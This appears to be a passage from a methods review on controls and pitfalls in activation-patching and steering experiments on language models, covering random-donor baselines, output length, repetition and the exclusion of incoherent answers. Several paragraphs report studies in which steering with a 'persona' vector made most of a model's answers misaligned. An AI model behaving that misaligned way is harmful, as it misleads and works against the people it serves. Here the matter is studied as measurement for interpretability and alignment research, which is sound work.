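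Akarlar used both unpatched samples and donors from other prompts. *SCIT* shows why an unrelated donor is useful. In one of its latent-reasoning models, a matched donor produced the expected new answer in 96.7% of samples, compared with 1.7% for a random donor. But 84.3% of the random donor's samples gave an answer outside the set of expected ones, so counting every changed answer as a success would have made the two donors look similar.

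Narrower controls can test what the donor's state contains. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a donor prompt with the same rule but different words, so any remaining effect can't depend on the particular words. It also patches the same number of randomly chosen attention heads. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) inserts the same states at an unrelated position and, separately, patches after the model has given its answer.

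A random change can raise the score used to judge a patch. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) measured how often a model's next character matched the donor's. The rate was 6.7% in both the clean run and the null patch, but 29.0% with a random control. A real patch that reached 29% would therefore score well above the clean run but no better than the random control.

The choice of control also changes the apparent size of an effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories towards or away from "social" events. At one strength, the rate of social events was 23.7 percentage points higher when steering towards them than when steering in a random direction. The random direction had lowered the rate by 6.6 points, so the increase over no steering was about 17 points. By contrast, *Hidden Commitment* (2026) steered a model's choice between two documents and found that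 a random direction left the rate at 51.0–52.3%, close to the unsteered 51.5%.

One random direction may be unusually harmful or harmless, so it is better to try many. *Represented but misread* (2026) ranks each steering effect among the effects of 100 random directions of matched size. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 random directions, and with exactly 19, the real effect must be larger than the effects of all 19.

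### Longer and more repetitive texts

A patch can change how often an outcome appears just by changing how much the model writes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of apologising in each stretch of 100 tokens. An apology then appears in 32% of texts with 360 tokens and 65% of texts with 1,000 tokens, even though the chance per 100 tokens is the same.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steering Llama-3.3-70B towards compassion at constant strength increased the average answer length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the model would probably have written more without the limit. The study therefore used only the first 50 tokens to measure how far steering moved the activations and how probable the text was under the unsteered model. It still scored the full answers for compassion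 and coherence.

Using the same number of tokens from every answer makes these measurements easier to compare, but a 50-token window covers only 14% of a 360-token answer and 5% of a 1,000-token one. It misses effects that build up slowly and repetition that starts later. In the study's ten-turn conversations, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under constant steering.

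Truncation also makes changes in rare outcomes harder to detect. If a patch doubles the chance of an apology from 10% to 20% per 100 tokens, detecting the difference takes about 65 texts per condition at 360 tokens, but about 380 at 50 tokens. Reporting the result at several lengths and treating length as a separate outcome is more informative. A text that reaches the token limit before the answer appears should count as unfinished, since the model might have answered correctly with more tokens.

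Repetition can also distort averages. If five texts out of 100 get stuck in loops of 1,000 tokens and the others have 100 tokens each, those five contribute 34% of all tokens. Averaging within each text first gives every text the same weight. Repetition increases in long conversations even without steering, so the steering study reports the unsteered rate alongside the steered one.

### Discarding incoherent texts

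Researchers often exclude incoherent answers before calculating a rate. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), for example, drops answers with a coherence score of 50 or less out of 100. This is reasonable because a judge may mistake meaningless text for misaligned text. But if the patch causes the incoherence, excluding those answers can make the patch appear to have an effect that it doesn't have.

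Suppose a model answers 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and 20 of the easy answers and none of the hard ones are polite. A patch garbles 40 of the hard answers and changes nothing else. The share of coherent answers that are polite rises from 20% (20 of 100) to 33% (20 of 60), although the patch made no answer more polite. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) makes the same point about comparing only the questions that a model answers. If training changes which questions the model answers, the two conditions cover different questions, and careful reporting can't repair the comparison.

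Nadaf's experiments show how much the choice of denominator matters. At one strength, adding a "persona" vector to an ordinary model made 45.4% of its answers misaligned, and 98.1% were coherent. At the next strength, only 4.7% were coherent, and the misaligned share of all answers fell to 5.4%. (The misaligned share can exceed the coherent share because Nadaf averages the misalignment rate by prompt and leaves out answers on some topics.) Yet 87.4% of the coherent answers were misaligned, so the fall to 5.4% doesn't mean that the model had recovered. The 87.4% is also hard to interpret because it comes from about 33 of 700 answers, which may not be typical.

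At this higher strength, a random vector of the same size left 87% of the answers coherent, so much of the damage came from the persona vector's direction and not only its size.

One way to check a comparison is to repeat it using only the items that both conditions answered coherently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) did this for fine-tuned models, and the new results correlated perfectly with the original ones, so a mismatch between the items is unlikely to explain its findings. The check is less useful when a patch makes many texts incoherent, because it excludes every item that either model failed to answer coherently.

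A safer approach is to keep every text and report the shares that show the outcome, are coherent but don't show it, and are incoherent, much as Loos and Eberle report repetition loops separately. The experimenter can then calculate how much the incoherent texts could change the result. In the politeness example, 20 of 100 patched answers are polite and 40 are incoherent. If those 40 had been coherent, the politeness rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 60%. The clean rate of 20% is within that range, so these results can't establish that the patch made the model more polite.
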